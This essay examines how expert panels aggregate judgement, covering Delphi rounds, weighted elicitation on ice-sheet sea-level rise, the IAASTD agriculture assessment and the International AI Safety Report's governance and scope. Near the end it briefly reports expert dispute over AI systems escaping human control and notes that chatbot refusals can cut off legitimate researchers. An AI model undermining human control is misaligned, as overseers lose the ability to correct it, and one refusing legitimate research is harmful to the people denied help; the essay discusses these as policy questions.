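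The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects opinions without a meeting. An organiser asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, circulates an anonymous summary, and asks again, usually for two or three more rounds. Suppose five experts think the ice sheets will add 5, 10, 10, 20 and 80 centimetres to sea level, and the fifth explains that an ice shelf is close to breaking up. In the next round the estimates are 10, 15, 15, 30 and 70. The median has risen from 10 to 15 because the others read a good argument from someone whose rank they did not know.

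The estimates might also have converged because the fifth expert got tired of disagreeing and lowered their estimate to 20. The agreement would then leave the organiser with less information. A panel that uses Delphi rounds should therefore publish both the first and last estimates, and the reasons people gave for changing them.

#### Weighted judgements about the ice

Structured expert elicitation keeps the differences between experts and weights their judgements, often by how well they have done on test questions. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts first answer questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, so that the true answer should fall between the low and high values nine times out of ten. An expert whose ranges contain the true answer only five times out of ten is overconfident.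 Experts get more weight if their ranges are reliable and narrow enough to be informative.

Suppose three experts put the chance that the ice sheets will add more than half a metre by 2100 at 20%, 2% and 5%. With equal weights, the panel would report 9%. If the first expert did much better on the test questions and the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the result is about 15%. But the weights help only if the test questions measure forecasting skill, and an expert who accurately recalls last decade's ice losses may be no better than the others at forecasting a collapse that nobody has seen.

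For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked specialists about the two ice sheets in a warmer world. They obtained these contributions to sea-level rise by 2100:

| Warming | Median | Level with a 5% chance of more |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The figures exclude the rise from warmer water and mountain glaciers. Even the lower median is far above the 3 centimetres that the 2007 report assumed for faster ice flow. The experts' uncertainty had also grown since the panel's 2013 assessment, as it had between 2001 and 2007. Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider a total rise of more than two metres this century. Willy Aspinall, a co-author, warned in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the "likely" range, as the panel had in 2013,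 would probably lead to a poor understanding of the true risks.

In 2021 the panel followed some of this advice. Its likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 ran from 28 centimetres, the low end for the lowest-emission scenario, to 101 centimetres, the high end for the highest. The panel added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about the ice, and attached "low confidence" to this. It drew partly on the expert elicitation. Coastal planners now had a number for the danger and a warning that the number had little support, whereas in 2007 they had to find the danger in the text below a table.

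Published extreme figures can still be wrong. A Dartmouth-led study used detailed models of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and found a rapid collapse this century highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024). Other researchers think governments may have to plan for at least one metre of sea-level rise and want the panel's next assessment to keep covering such risks, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026). The 2021 format can accommodate both views because later authors can revise the extreme figure or its confidence rating without changing the main range.

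### When majorities contradict themselves

Weighted averages work for a single quantity such as sea level. A panel that combines several judgements into one verdict faces another difficulty, known as the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether an AI model poses an unacceptable risk. Its members agree that it does if two things are true: the model gives serious help with a harm, such as forging identity documents, and help of that kind is unacceptable.

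| Member | The model gives serious help | Such help is unacceptable | The risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B thinks the help is serious but tolerable, perhaps because the same skill lets border officers spot forgeries. C would not tolerate serious help but thinks this model gives very little. Each member's views are consistent. If the panel votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it reports an unacceptable risk, although two of its three members disagree. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it reports an acceptable risk but can't explain why, because a majority accepts each of the premises that imply the opposite.

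List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond this example. If a procedure works for any combination of consistent opinions, counts every member equally and treats every proposition in the same way, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

One response is to stop giving every member an equal vote on every question. The technical members could decide whether the help is serious, and the legal and ethics members whether such help is unacceptable. The panel will then never contradict itself, but its result depends on who holds which post, even if no one's views change. If B is the engineer, the help is judged serious, A and C agree that such help is unacceptable, and the panel reports an unacceptable risk. If C is the engineer, the help is judged not serious, and the panel reports the opposite. If A is the engineer, B and C split on whether such help is unacceptable.

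This division of labour also assumes that the first question is purely technical, but "serious" is partly a value judgement. B may count any help that saves a forger a week, while C calls the same help minor because forgers can already find most of it with a search engine. The legal and ethics members should therefore help define "serious" before the engineers test the model. The panel could also publish the whole table instead of only its verdict. A minister would then know that two members accept each premise but only one accepts both, and could see which disagreement to settle next.

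The panel can also avoid the contradiction by reporting only what every member accepts. If all the members accept both premises, they must all accept the conclusion. But here no claim has unanimous support, so the panel would have nothing to report. The 2007 climate report was in a similar position on rapid ice flow when it gave its range for sea-level rise.

### Consensus or published disagreement

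Consensus in an assessment panel normally means that no member openly opposes a statement, which is weaker than every member endorsing it. Hulme gives the main reasons for seeking it. Trained people who apply the same rules of reasoning to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, so disagreement may mean they have more work to do. Consensus also gives governments a common starting point. For many years, climate policy debates relied on the climate panel's agreed estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. A divided panel would have given people who opposed any action an easy excuse.

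But if a panel's authority rests on everyone agreeing, its critics need only find one scientist who disagrees. Skilled people do reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Hulme cites an experiment in which Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, though any one team's report, read alone, would have looked like a settled answer.

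In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore defended a kind of consensus in which a member who still doubts a finding can let it stand as the group's position because the others have listened to the objection and answered it. On Hulme's account, they thought a demand for unanimity could be pernicious because it encourages experts to agree too early to protect the group's authority. They cared more about whether the members reached their position by a fair and honest process. Their kind of consensus allows the objection to be published, and it would have allowed the 2007 report to include several estimates of the ice's contribution to sea-level rise, with a note on who preferred which.

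Critics who want to go further compare panels with courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority even when the vote is close. David Guston, who developed the idea of the boundary organisation, has proposed that scientific panels vote openly instead of hiding their differences "beneath a cloak of consensus". The comparison with courts is imperfect, because a five-to-four ruling still binds everyone, while an assessment panel can only persuade, and a close vote may persuade hardly anybody. A close vote would still accurately reflect what the experts think, and a government might reasonably take more precautions after a vote of eleven to nine than after one of nineteen to one.

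Even real agreement can be a poor guide to the truth. Hulme reports three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The members must share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence must support the same conclusion, and the members must come from diverse social backgrounds. The economists who agreed in 1995 on unequal values for lives may well have failed the third condition, which is also the hardest for a panel to fix once its authors are in place.

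A panel can agree on one question and disagree on another. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, scientific bodies concluded that the approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones, and much of the argument moved on to ethics, economics and who controls the technology. A panel would obscure this difference if it announced a consensus on "the risks" of these crops or called the whole subject disputed.

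Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, wants his field to build more agreement, and proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the leading AI research conference organise the work. He admires how the climate panel's authors meet repeatedly and argue towards agreement without voting, and how they use calibrated terms where they can't agree. His proposal leaves room for dissent, which is sensible in a field where the evidence changes so quickly. The 2007 report left out some of the new ice estimates partly because they had not yet passed peer review. The same rule would be a much bigger problem for an AI panel, since a model may be out of date before a journal publishes the first careful study of it.

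## Why companies left the international agriculture assessment of 2008

Monsanto and Syngenta, two large makers of genetically modified seeds, left the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) in late 2007, a few months before governments were due to approve its reports. Some critics concluded that politics had displaced science in the assessment. Its supporters thought the companies had left because they could no longer set the terms. In the climate panel, by contrast, governments and scientists who lost an argument usually stayed and complained afterwards.

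### How a question about GM crops became one about farming

World Bank officials discussed the science of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA has been changed in the laboratory, with biotechnology, pesticide and seed companies in 2000 and with non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 2001. The bank originally wanted to develop a policy on GM crops. But the NGOs pressed for a wider subject, and the organisers expanded it to all agricultural science and technology and then to local knowledge, according to *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010), a review by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group.

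Governments agreed in Nairobi in 2004 that the assessment would examine how knowledge, science and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and make farming sustainable. The World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Health Organization and four other international agencies sponsored it. The assessment cost about $12 million, or roughly $25 million including participants' unpaid time. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the governments that contributed. CropLife International, the trade association for pesticide and biotechnology firms, gave $125,000.

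The organisers copied the climate panel's government plenary and line-by-line approval, but added a governing Bureau in which governments held only half of the 60 seats. Companies, NGOs and producers' groups had six seats each, consumer groups had four and international institutions had eight. Syngenta and Greenpeace were both members of the Bureau. Robert Watson, who later chaired the biodiversity panel, directed the assessment. Its co-chairs were Judi Wakhungu, a Kenyan geologist who ran a policy institute in Nairobi, and Hans Herren, a Swiss entomologist.

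According to IAASTD's *Preface*, about 400 experts wrote one global report and five regional ones, working as individuals rather than as representatives of the groups that had nominated them. The rules required them to use local and traditional knowledge as well as laboratory science. One of the two lead authors of each chapter had to be a woman, and one had to come from a developing country. In *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD*, Labbouz and Treyer (2010) quote Rodney Brown, then an official at the US Department of Agriculture, as objecting that "not all input is equally valuable". They think the organisers should have decided beforehand how to treat the differences between kinds of knowledge. The biodiversity panel adopted its approach to Indigenous knowledge only in 2017.

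### The models that authors dropped

The first big fight was about economics. Watson had used scenarios in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and wanted the authors to do the same for agriculture up to 2050. Modellers at the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington offered to quantify four scenarios with their model of agricultural production and trade.

Ian Scoones of the Institute of Development Studies in Britain interviewed about 30 participants and reported in *The politics of global assessments* (2009) that many found the assessment's model narrow and its complexity intimidating. Some peer reviewers and NGO members said that it rested on outdated economic assumptions, and that other models could better show who would gain and who would lose. An author in the Africa group told him that the process had imposed the scenarios on them. The modellers answered that well-tested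 models gave the assessment an objective basis.

The authors eventually dropped most of this work but kept some simpler projections. According to the World Bank's reviewers, the decision was reportedly made while Watson and the chair were out of the room, though Watson later called the process legitimate. The reviewers thought it left the reports without a clear view of the next 50 years. Scoones sees the decision as a kind of success because the less powerful side won an argument over method.

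### The walkout

GM crops caused more trouble. One co-chair recalled that in the Bureau's early days "No one trusted anyone else" and one member kept walking out. The organisers avoided a simple vote for or against GM crops by asking which mix of technologies would serve different farmers, but the writing teams still had to address the crops. The companies emphasised what the crops could do under less restrictive regulation, while their opponents considered the evidence so far weak and pointed to the companies' control of seeds through patents.

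Nature's editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) reports that the draft summary gave more space to the risks of biotechnology than to its benefits. The draft described the evidence of high yields as inconclusive and warned that favouring biotechnology could strengthen the industry's hold on agricultural research in developing countries. CropLife told the journal that its members could not get their perspectives into the drafts, including their view that biotechnology is key to reducing hunger. As evidence, they cited rising demand for GM seed among farmers in developing countries.

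GMWatch's *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, a commentary hostile to the companies, says they left in October 2007. Syngenta's representative left the Bureau, and Monsanto stopped funding the work. Adam (2008) reported in the *Guardian* that the German firm BASF had also resigned, but the *Nature* editorial names only Syngenta and Monsanto. Deborah Keith, the Syngenta scientist who withdrew, wrote in *New Scientist* that the authors had disregarded the benefits of existing technologies and that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis". CropLife said it was open to rejoining, and it let the assessment keep the rest of its money.

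### Approval in Johannesburg

Delegates from 61 governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summary line by line. The World Bank's reviewers count 58 governments that accepted it and Scoones counts 57, a difference that Britain's late acceptance may explain. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it.

The United States, Canada and Australia all objected to the treatment of biotechnology and trade. The US delegation thought the text on new technologies lacked balance. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis", and Australia could not agree with all of the assertions and options. An annex recorded their reservations. China also complained that a section on biotechnology was unbalanced, so the criticism did not come only from rich food exporters.

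The approved text was milder than the argument around it. It recommended that biotechnology research follow local priorities identified through open and participatory processes. The summary for sub-Saharan Africa described some uses of genetic engineering as "hotly contested" and stressed that the region must be able to make informed decisions about them. NGOs and Watson found support in the same reports for different views. The NGOs celebrated in Johannesburg and announced that industrial agriculture was "a concept of the past", while Watson told a committee of the US House of Representatives that GM crops could offer a range of benefits in the longer term.

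### Whether politics displaced science

The best evidence for the companies' complaint comes from the World Bank's reviewers, who checked the 23 references in a key section on GM plants in the global report. About half of the references reported neutral findings, and nearly all the others were negative or cautionary, but the section presented 19 of the 23 in a way that would worry a policymaker. Another chapter stated that giving up GM methods would slow research and probably leave people more vulnerable to climate shocks, but little of this reached the summaries.

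The reviewers worked for the organisation that had originally wanted a GM policy, and they favoured keeping GM crops among the options. They also looked closely at only a few references. *Nature*'s editors agreed that the draft was "over-cautious and unbalanced", but said its underlying idea, that biotechnology alone cannot reduce hunger, was mainstream. They pointed to *Halving Hunger*, a report for the UN secretary-general that did not include expanding biotechnology among its seven main recommendations, even though Florence Wambugu, perhaps the strongest advocate of biotechnology in Africa, helped write it.

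The slant probably began with the choice of authors. Staff in Washington handled the nominations, and a candidate was accepted unless four members of the Bureau objected. Some members said they had too little time to consider individual authors. One participant called the process "a battle for control of the pen". The Pesticide Action Network's North American branch had widely invited people to take part, and one of its staff wrote that the assessment needed authors who would examine corporate power critically. Authors from rich countries were not paid, which the reviewers thought favoured people with "an axe to grind".

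In a survey for the World Bank, Elliott, Trigo and colleagues (*Independent Evaluation of IAASTD*, 2009) found that 46% of participants from international research centres and technical agencies rated the selection of authors below average, compared with 8% of those from NGOs.

Keith's complaint about social science is much weaker. Biologists can measure whether a GM maize plant resists insects, but whether a poor farmer gains also depends on the price of the seed, the terms of the patent and who else can sell her seed. Economists and sociologists study these factors. The companies were also asking the authors to give weight to crops that nobody had grown yet, which depends as much on judgement about the future as on evidence.

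### Whether the firms left because they had lost control

Scoones thinks the industry could not accept a compromise framed by interests other than its own. The industry had expected something different, and in 2006 a biotechnology organisation with industry funding was still telling its readers that the IAASTD would provide a scientific assessment of biotech crops. Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* (2009) adds that the companies had helped to choose the lead authors whose findings they then rejected. Some supporters of the assessment suspected that the companies left to discredit it. Their commentary, reprinted as Global Agriculture's *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD*, argues that people usually abandon such negotiations for that reason, but nobody has shown that this was the companies' motive.

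The timing doesn't fit very well with the explanation that the companies left because the question was widened. Governments had settled on the wider question in 2004, and the companies worked within it for three years. According to industry representatives, the Bureau decided in July 2007 to ask authors for a more balanced text, but the request was passed on without conviction. The companies left about three months later. If this account is right, they had tried the remedy open to them and it had failed. Losing control of the question probably made them unwilling to accept the compromise, and the careless selection of authors gave them a respectable reason to refuse it.

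Labbouz and Treyer note that the organisers aimed for a common vision of agriculture but had no way to settle disputes between people with conflicting visions. Herren said that halfway through they could not reach consensus, and that "Now Greenpeace and Monsanto continue to beat each other up".

### What became of the findings

The reports had little influence at first. By October 2009 the World Bank's reviewers had found 22 citations of them in academic databases, compared with 52 for the bank's own 2008 report on agriculture, which had cost about a fifth as much. They found no country that had changed its research strategy in response to the IAASTD. Evaluators telephoned about 130 people in Africa who had attended agricultural conferences, and 11% knew the IAASTD better than the climate panel or the bank's report.

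Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* attributes part of this to the late withdrawals, which it says made governments and scientists slower to accept the reports. But the publisher had the right to keep the full reports off the internet for six months, and the secretariat closed soon after Johannesburg. The climate and biodiversity panels still have staff and member governments to defend a report after its approval.

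Labbouz and Treyer report that participants in later FAO initiatives used and discussed the IAASTD's results. These initiatives were the reform of the FAO's committee on food security after the food crisis of 2008, the creation of a panel of experts to advise that committee, and a forum in October 2009 on how to feed the world in 2050. However, a participant in an FAO meeting on the same subject in June told the World Bank's reviewers that nobody there had mentioned the results. Ideas also spread through people who worked on more than one assessment. A contributor to IAASTD+10, a later follow-up, had been a coordinating lead author of the biodiversity panel's global assessment, according to Global Agriculture's *Authors and editors*.

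### Who was included, and who stopped supporting it

Supporters of narrower panels could cite the IAASTD as proof that including more people drives technical experts away. The survey by Elliott and colleagues gives this some support. It asked participants how useful the reports were for discussions with policymakers:

| Where respondents worked | Useful or better | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs and other civil society groups | 83% | 13% |
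| National universities | 66% | 15% |
| National agricultural research institutes | 56% | 16% |
| International research centres and technical agencies | 27% | 41% |

The others gave no answer. The question offered three favourable answers and one unfavourable, and the results by workplace left out the eight respondents from companies. Still, the international centres, which breed many of the crops grown in poor countries, were clearly unhappy, while most university researchers were not. The centres did not break with the assessment entirely. Their executive complained that the reports minimised the benefits of biotechnology, but Herren presented the findings at a global conference on agricultural research that their network co-organised in March 2010.

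The case provides much less evidence about including people from the Global South. About 70% of the authors and review editors came from OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Everyone Scoones spoke to recognised that farmers and their organisations had barely taken part. La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, deliberately stayed out, and NGOs spoke for small farmers without any mandate from them. Some company and government participants, who also had no mandate from farmers, said that GM crops worried northern NGOs more than southern farmers. The assessment could not settle this because so few farmers took part.

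The World Bank's reviewers suggested that future assessments begin with small teams, which would examine the disputed topics and take evidence widely, then test their findings on the full group and publish any remaining disagreements. This approach might have kept the companies involved for longer. The reviewers also wanted an outside institution with no stake in the result to check that the small teams were chosen fairly.

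## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report works much as the World Bank's reviewers recommended after the agriculture assessment, with a small team writing the draft and a larger group reviewing it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The British government commissioned this "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's systems, agreed to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and the second edition in February 2026.

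### Who has the final say

The UK government said that the climate panel's practice had helped inspire the report's rules, but the rules give Bengio far more power than anyone has at the climate panel. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he chooses the writers and senior advisers and has the final decision on the scope and wording. The UN and each country that attended the summit nominate one member each to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during each report and comments on drafts. The writers may cite high-quality work that has not passed peer review, and they make no policy recommendations.

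When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat, which British officials help to run, first look for wording that everyone can accept. If that fails, Bengio decides. A near-final draft then goes back to the panel, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did so in 2024, complaining that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". Unlike the coalition at the climate panel's Berlin session, governments cannot delete anything from the report, but they have not agreed to its text either.

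A lot therefore depends on Bengio's fairness. He is also prominent in the debate and has warned publicly that science cannot yet guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The rules' protections against a biased chair are the published objections and a requirement to present disagreement among experts objectively.

In his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting on the draft. By November 2025 the official description of its role was narrower. According to a notice in the second of that autumn's updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeats the notice. It protects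 officials who could not commit their governments to a policy, but taken literally, it also means that a nominee from Nairobi or Jakarta advised on the text's accuracy and not on which harms it should cover. Bengio writes in the 2026 foreword that he and his colleagues narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but he does not say there whom they consulted.

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, saw himself as a conduit for the knowledge of his country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025).

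### Who writes and who comments

The 2026 edition lists its contributors' institutions but not their disciplines, so any count by discipline is approximate. The table counts people as coming from the Global South if their institution or nominating country is there. The Global South here includes China and Chile, although Chile is now a high-income country.

| Group | Size | Global South | Law and ethics |
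|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 | 1 | At least 2 philosophers, no obvious lawyer |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 4 | 2 lawyers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 29 countries, 3 organisations | 10 countries | 1 nominee in a legal post |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | At least 5 | 3 law centres, 1 ethics centre |
| Company reviewers | 18 | 2 | None evident |

Thirty of the writers work at institutions in Europe or North America, two list themselves as independent, and one works for Concordia AI in Beijing. None lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The senior advisers include computer scientists from Brazil, Chile and China, as well as one person from Kenya and one from India who work for international organisations. About 17 of the 24 advisers are computer scientists or engineers. The others include an economist, a political scientist, a sociologist and the two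 lawyers, Vidushi Marda and Lee Tiedrich.

People from the Global South make up 3% of the writers, while Global South countries make up about a third of the panel, which can comment but not decide. Lawyers also take part mostly as advisers and reviewers. Ethics is better represented, because one of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, is a philosopher. The reviewers include research groups from Kenya, Rwanda and India, as well as Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy in Australia. But the writers incorporate comments only "where appropriate", and outsiders can't see which ones they rejected.

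### The American seat

The panel's membership goes back to the guest list for Bletchley. The rules call for a review after each summit, yet no new country had joined by February 2026. Since the interim report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had gained a seat and the United States had lost one. That kept the number of nominators at 32, but in 2026 only 29 were countries, out of 193 UN members. Most of the rest have had little part in other efforts either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures showing that seven countries had joined all of seven major AI governance initiatives, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

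The United States took part from the start, with Saif Khan of the Commerce Department on the panel in 2024. The UK government's July 2025 list of members names Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the US representative. The panel still had 30 countries in the November 2025 update, but the United States was no longer listed in the second edition, published in February 2026.

Bengio has confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, so it is unknown whether Washington objected to something in the text or wanted no part in such projects. The decision fits the administration's general position on AI safety. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit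 in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later, a federal standards agency told its partner scientists to drop the term "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them.

The loss of US government backing probably made little difference to the report's content. Nine of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The loss may matter more to the report's influence, because the US government has more power over those companies than any other government does.

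### Biological weapons and jobs

On most technical questions, Bengio and colleagues explain carefully what the evidence can support. For example, in the section on biological and chemical weapons, they report that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. They add that an attacker would also need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and that specialists disagree about how much these barriers still protect people.

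The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another with only the internet. Security laws and weapons treaties make such studies hard to run, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the samples were small and that the studies go out of date quickly. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

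"Could not rule out" is a low standard of proof, which suits companies that consider a missed hazard much worse than a false alarm. Bengio and colleagues describe the companies' choice without discussing whether it is right. They say that restrictions could hamper legitimate research, but do not say whose research. If a chatbot refuses a vaccine researcher's question, a researcher in Boston can ask a colleague, while one at a small laboratory in Malawi may have nobody to ask.

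The section on jobs discusses more openly how AI's effects differ between rich and poor countries. AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. One estimate is that AI will add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. AI might also remove a traditional route out of poverty if companies automate the service work they now send abroad.

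Bengio and colleagues describe the central problem for policymakers as supporting displaced workers "without stalling productivity growth", which is a trade-off within one economy. A finance minister in Kenya might think the bigger question is whether countries that gain from automation owe anything to countries that lose the work. The section presents evidence for asking this question but leaves it out, and doesn't acknowledge that this framing was a choice. The chapter on human autonomy is more open about values. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, explains what that involves, and acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI.

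The 2024 interim report went further in its chapter on fairness, which began from the fact that people disagree about what fairness is. Its example was COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. By some measures it was biased against African Americans and by others it was not. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
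| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the people labelled high-risk go on to reoffend, so the label means the same thing for everyone. But 10 of the 50 people in group A who never reoffend get the label (20%), compared with 4 of 80 in group B (5%), so they are four times as likely to face its consequences. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect prediction can equalise every such measure, so somebody has to decide which one matters most. Bengio's interim report described this problem and also cited researchers who think the measures can come much closer together in practice. The 2026 edition no longer covers bias.

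### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

They give four reasons for the delay. First, developers cannot fully predict or explain what their models do, and tests before release often miss what happens afterwards. In one study, models trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while scoring about as well as before on standard tests. Second, companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Third, competition rewards speed over caution. Fourth, legislation takes years, while models improve from month to month.

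A simple calculation shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million, the probability that a hazard is real is 30%, and a year's research would settle the matter. If the hazard is real, it will do $4 million of damage in that year. Acting now costs $2 million. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard is imaginary and $6 million if it is real, which makes an expected cost of $1.8 million, so waiting is slightly better. If the damage in that year would be $8 million, the expected cost of waiting is $3 million, and the government should act now. In general, with a safeguard that costs c and a probability p, waiting is better only if the damage in the meantime is less than

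c × (1 − p) / p,

which is about $4.7 million here. The formula assumes that the safeguard works and that the research finishes on time. The second assumption is often false for AI, and when it fails the case for acting early gets stronger. The answer also depends on whose damage the government counts.

Bengio and colleagues leave this weighing to governments, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should. But Jeffrey wanted scientists to give probabilities, and the 2026 edition gives none for the most disputed risks. One of these is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no practical way to regain it. Some experts find even human extinction plausible in this case, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether systems will become capable enough to undermine human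 control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. This helps a minister see what evidence would change the experts' minds, but not how many experts hold each view.

The sections on biological risk and jobs also lack confidence ratings like the climate panel's. For the future pace of AI progress, however, the 2026 edition uses forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to acceleration. A single agreed projection would have hidden most of that range, as one did for sea level in 2007. The interim report had a page headed "Differing views". The 2026 edition lists no such page in its contents, although it states that contributors "differ on some points".

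### One report or two

In July 2024, while the UN was negotiating its own AI panel, experts met at a workshop to discuss how that panel and the International AI Safety Report should fit together. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single process could do everything. A report that includes every country and subject will be slow, while a fast, technically deep one needs independent scientists and unpublished company data, which gives governments less reason to accept the result.

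They therefore proposed two reports:

- The UN would cover a broad range of risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, with governments involved in the drafting, much as at the climate panel.
- Independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone, with governments doing little more than endorsing the questions.

The UN could formally request the annual report as evidence for its own report, and the two bodies could share advisers. But neither should wait for the other to publish, or press the other to harmonise findings. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process was possible, the UN should probably run it.

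The annual report would also need a permanent host, and they found no perfect candidate. The new network of national AI safety institutes had technical staff but included only a few friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but was seen as a rich countries' club. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent and inclusive, but its funding was uncertain. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term home. In 2026 its AI Security Institute was still doing so, together with Bengio's institute in Montreal.

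Pouget and colleagues recognized the main objection to their own plan, which is that a narrow scope can amount to ranking the dangers of the most advanced systems first. Facial recognition and recommendation algorithms already affect many people but fall outside that scope. The 2026 edition is narrower still, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. A footnote explains that the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

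Those subjects matter a great deal to some of the countries with no writer on the team. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the African Union's AI strategy of 2024, which sorts risks into four groups. Chinasa Okolo knows the safety report from the inside, having been one of the writers of the 2024 interim version. Comparing the strategy with the contents of the 2026 edition gives this picture:

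| African Union's category | Examples | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres' use of water | Dropped |
| System-level | Data protection, bias, discrimination | Dropped as separate subjects |
| Structural | Unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality, access to AI | Jobs covered, copyright dropped, access mentioned mainly through adoption rates |
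| African values | Misinformation, harm to human rights and democracy, loss of native knowledge | Manipulation covered, no chapter on the rest |

Okolo and Raji object when poorer countries join on the sidelines or sign agreements that others have already drafted. Their chapter covers AI governance in general, but a panel that gives "technical feedback only" on a scope it did not set comes close to what they describe.

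Bengio and colleagues reply that the narrower scope complements the work of the UN's AI panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. This reply has become stronger since February, because the UN panel has now addressed the dropped subjects. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first findings, published in July, cover seven areas, including human rights, the environment, culture and child safety. But the two reports divide the work fairly only if governments read both, and the one on advanced AI had a head start of more than two years. Its title also includes the word "safety", which may encourage officials to treat discrimination by a welfare office's software as something other than a safety problem.

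A second defence is that emerging risks also concern poorer countries. An engineered epidemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are few, and a cyberattack on a payments system could do great damage in a country where most people bank by phone. This is a good reason to keep these risks in an annual report but a weaker reason to leave others out, and people in those countries might still want a say in which risks come first.

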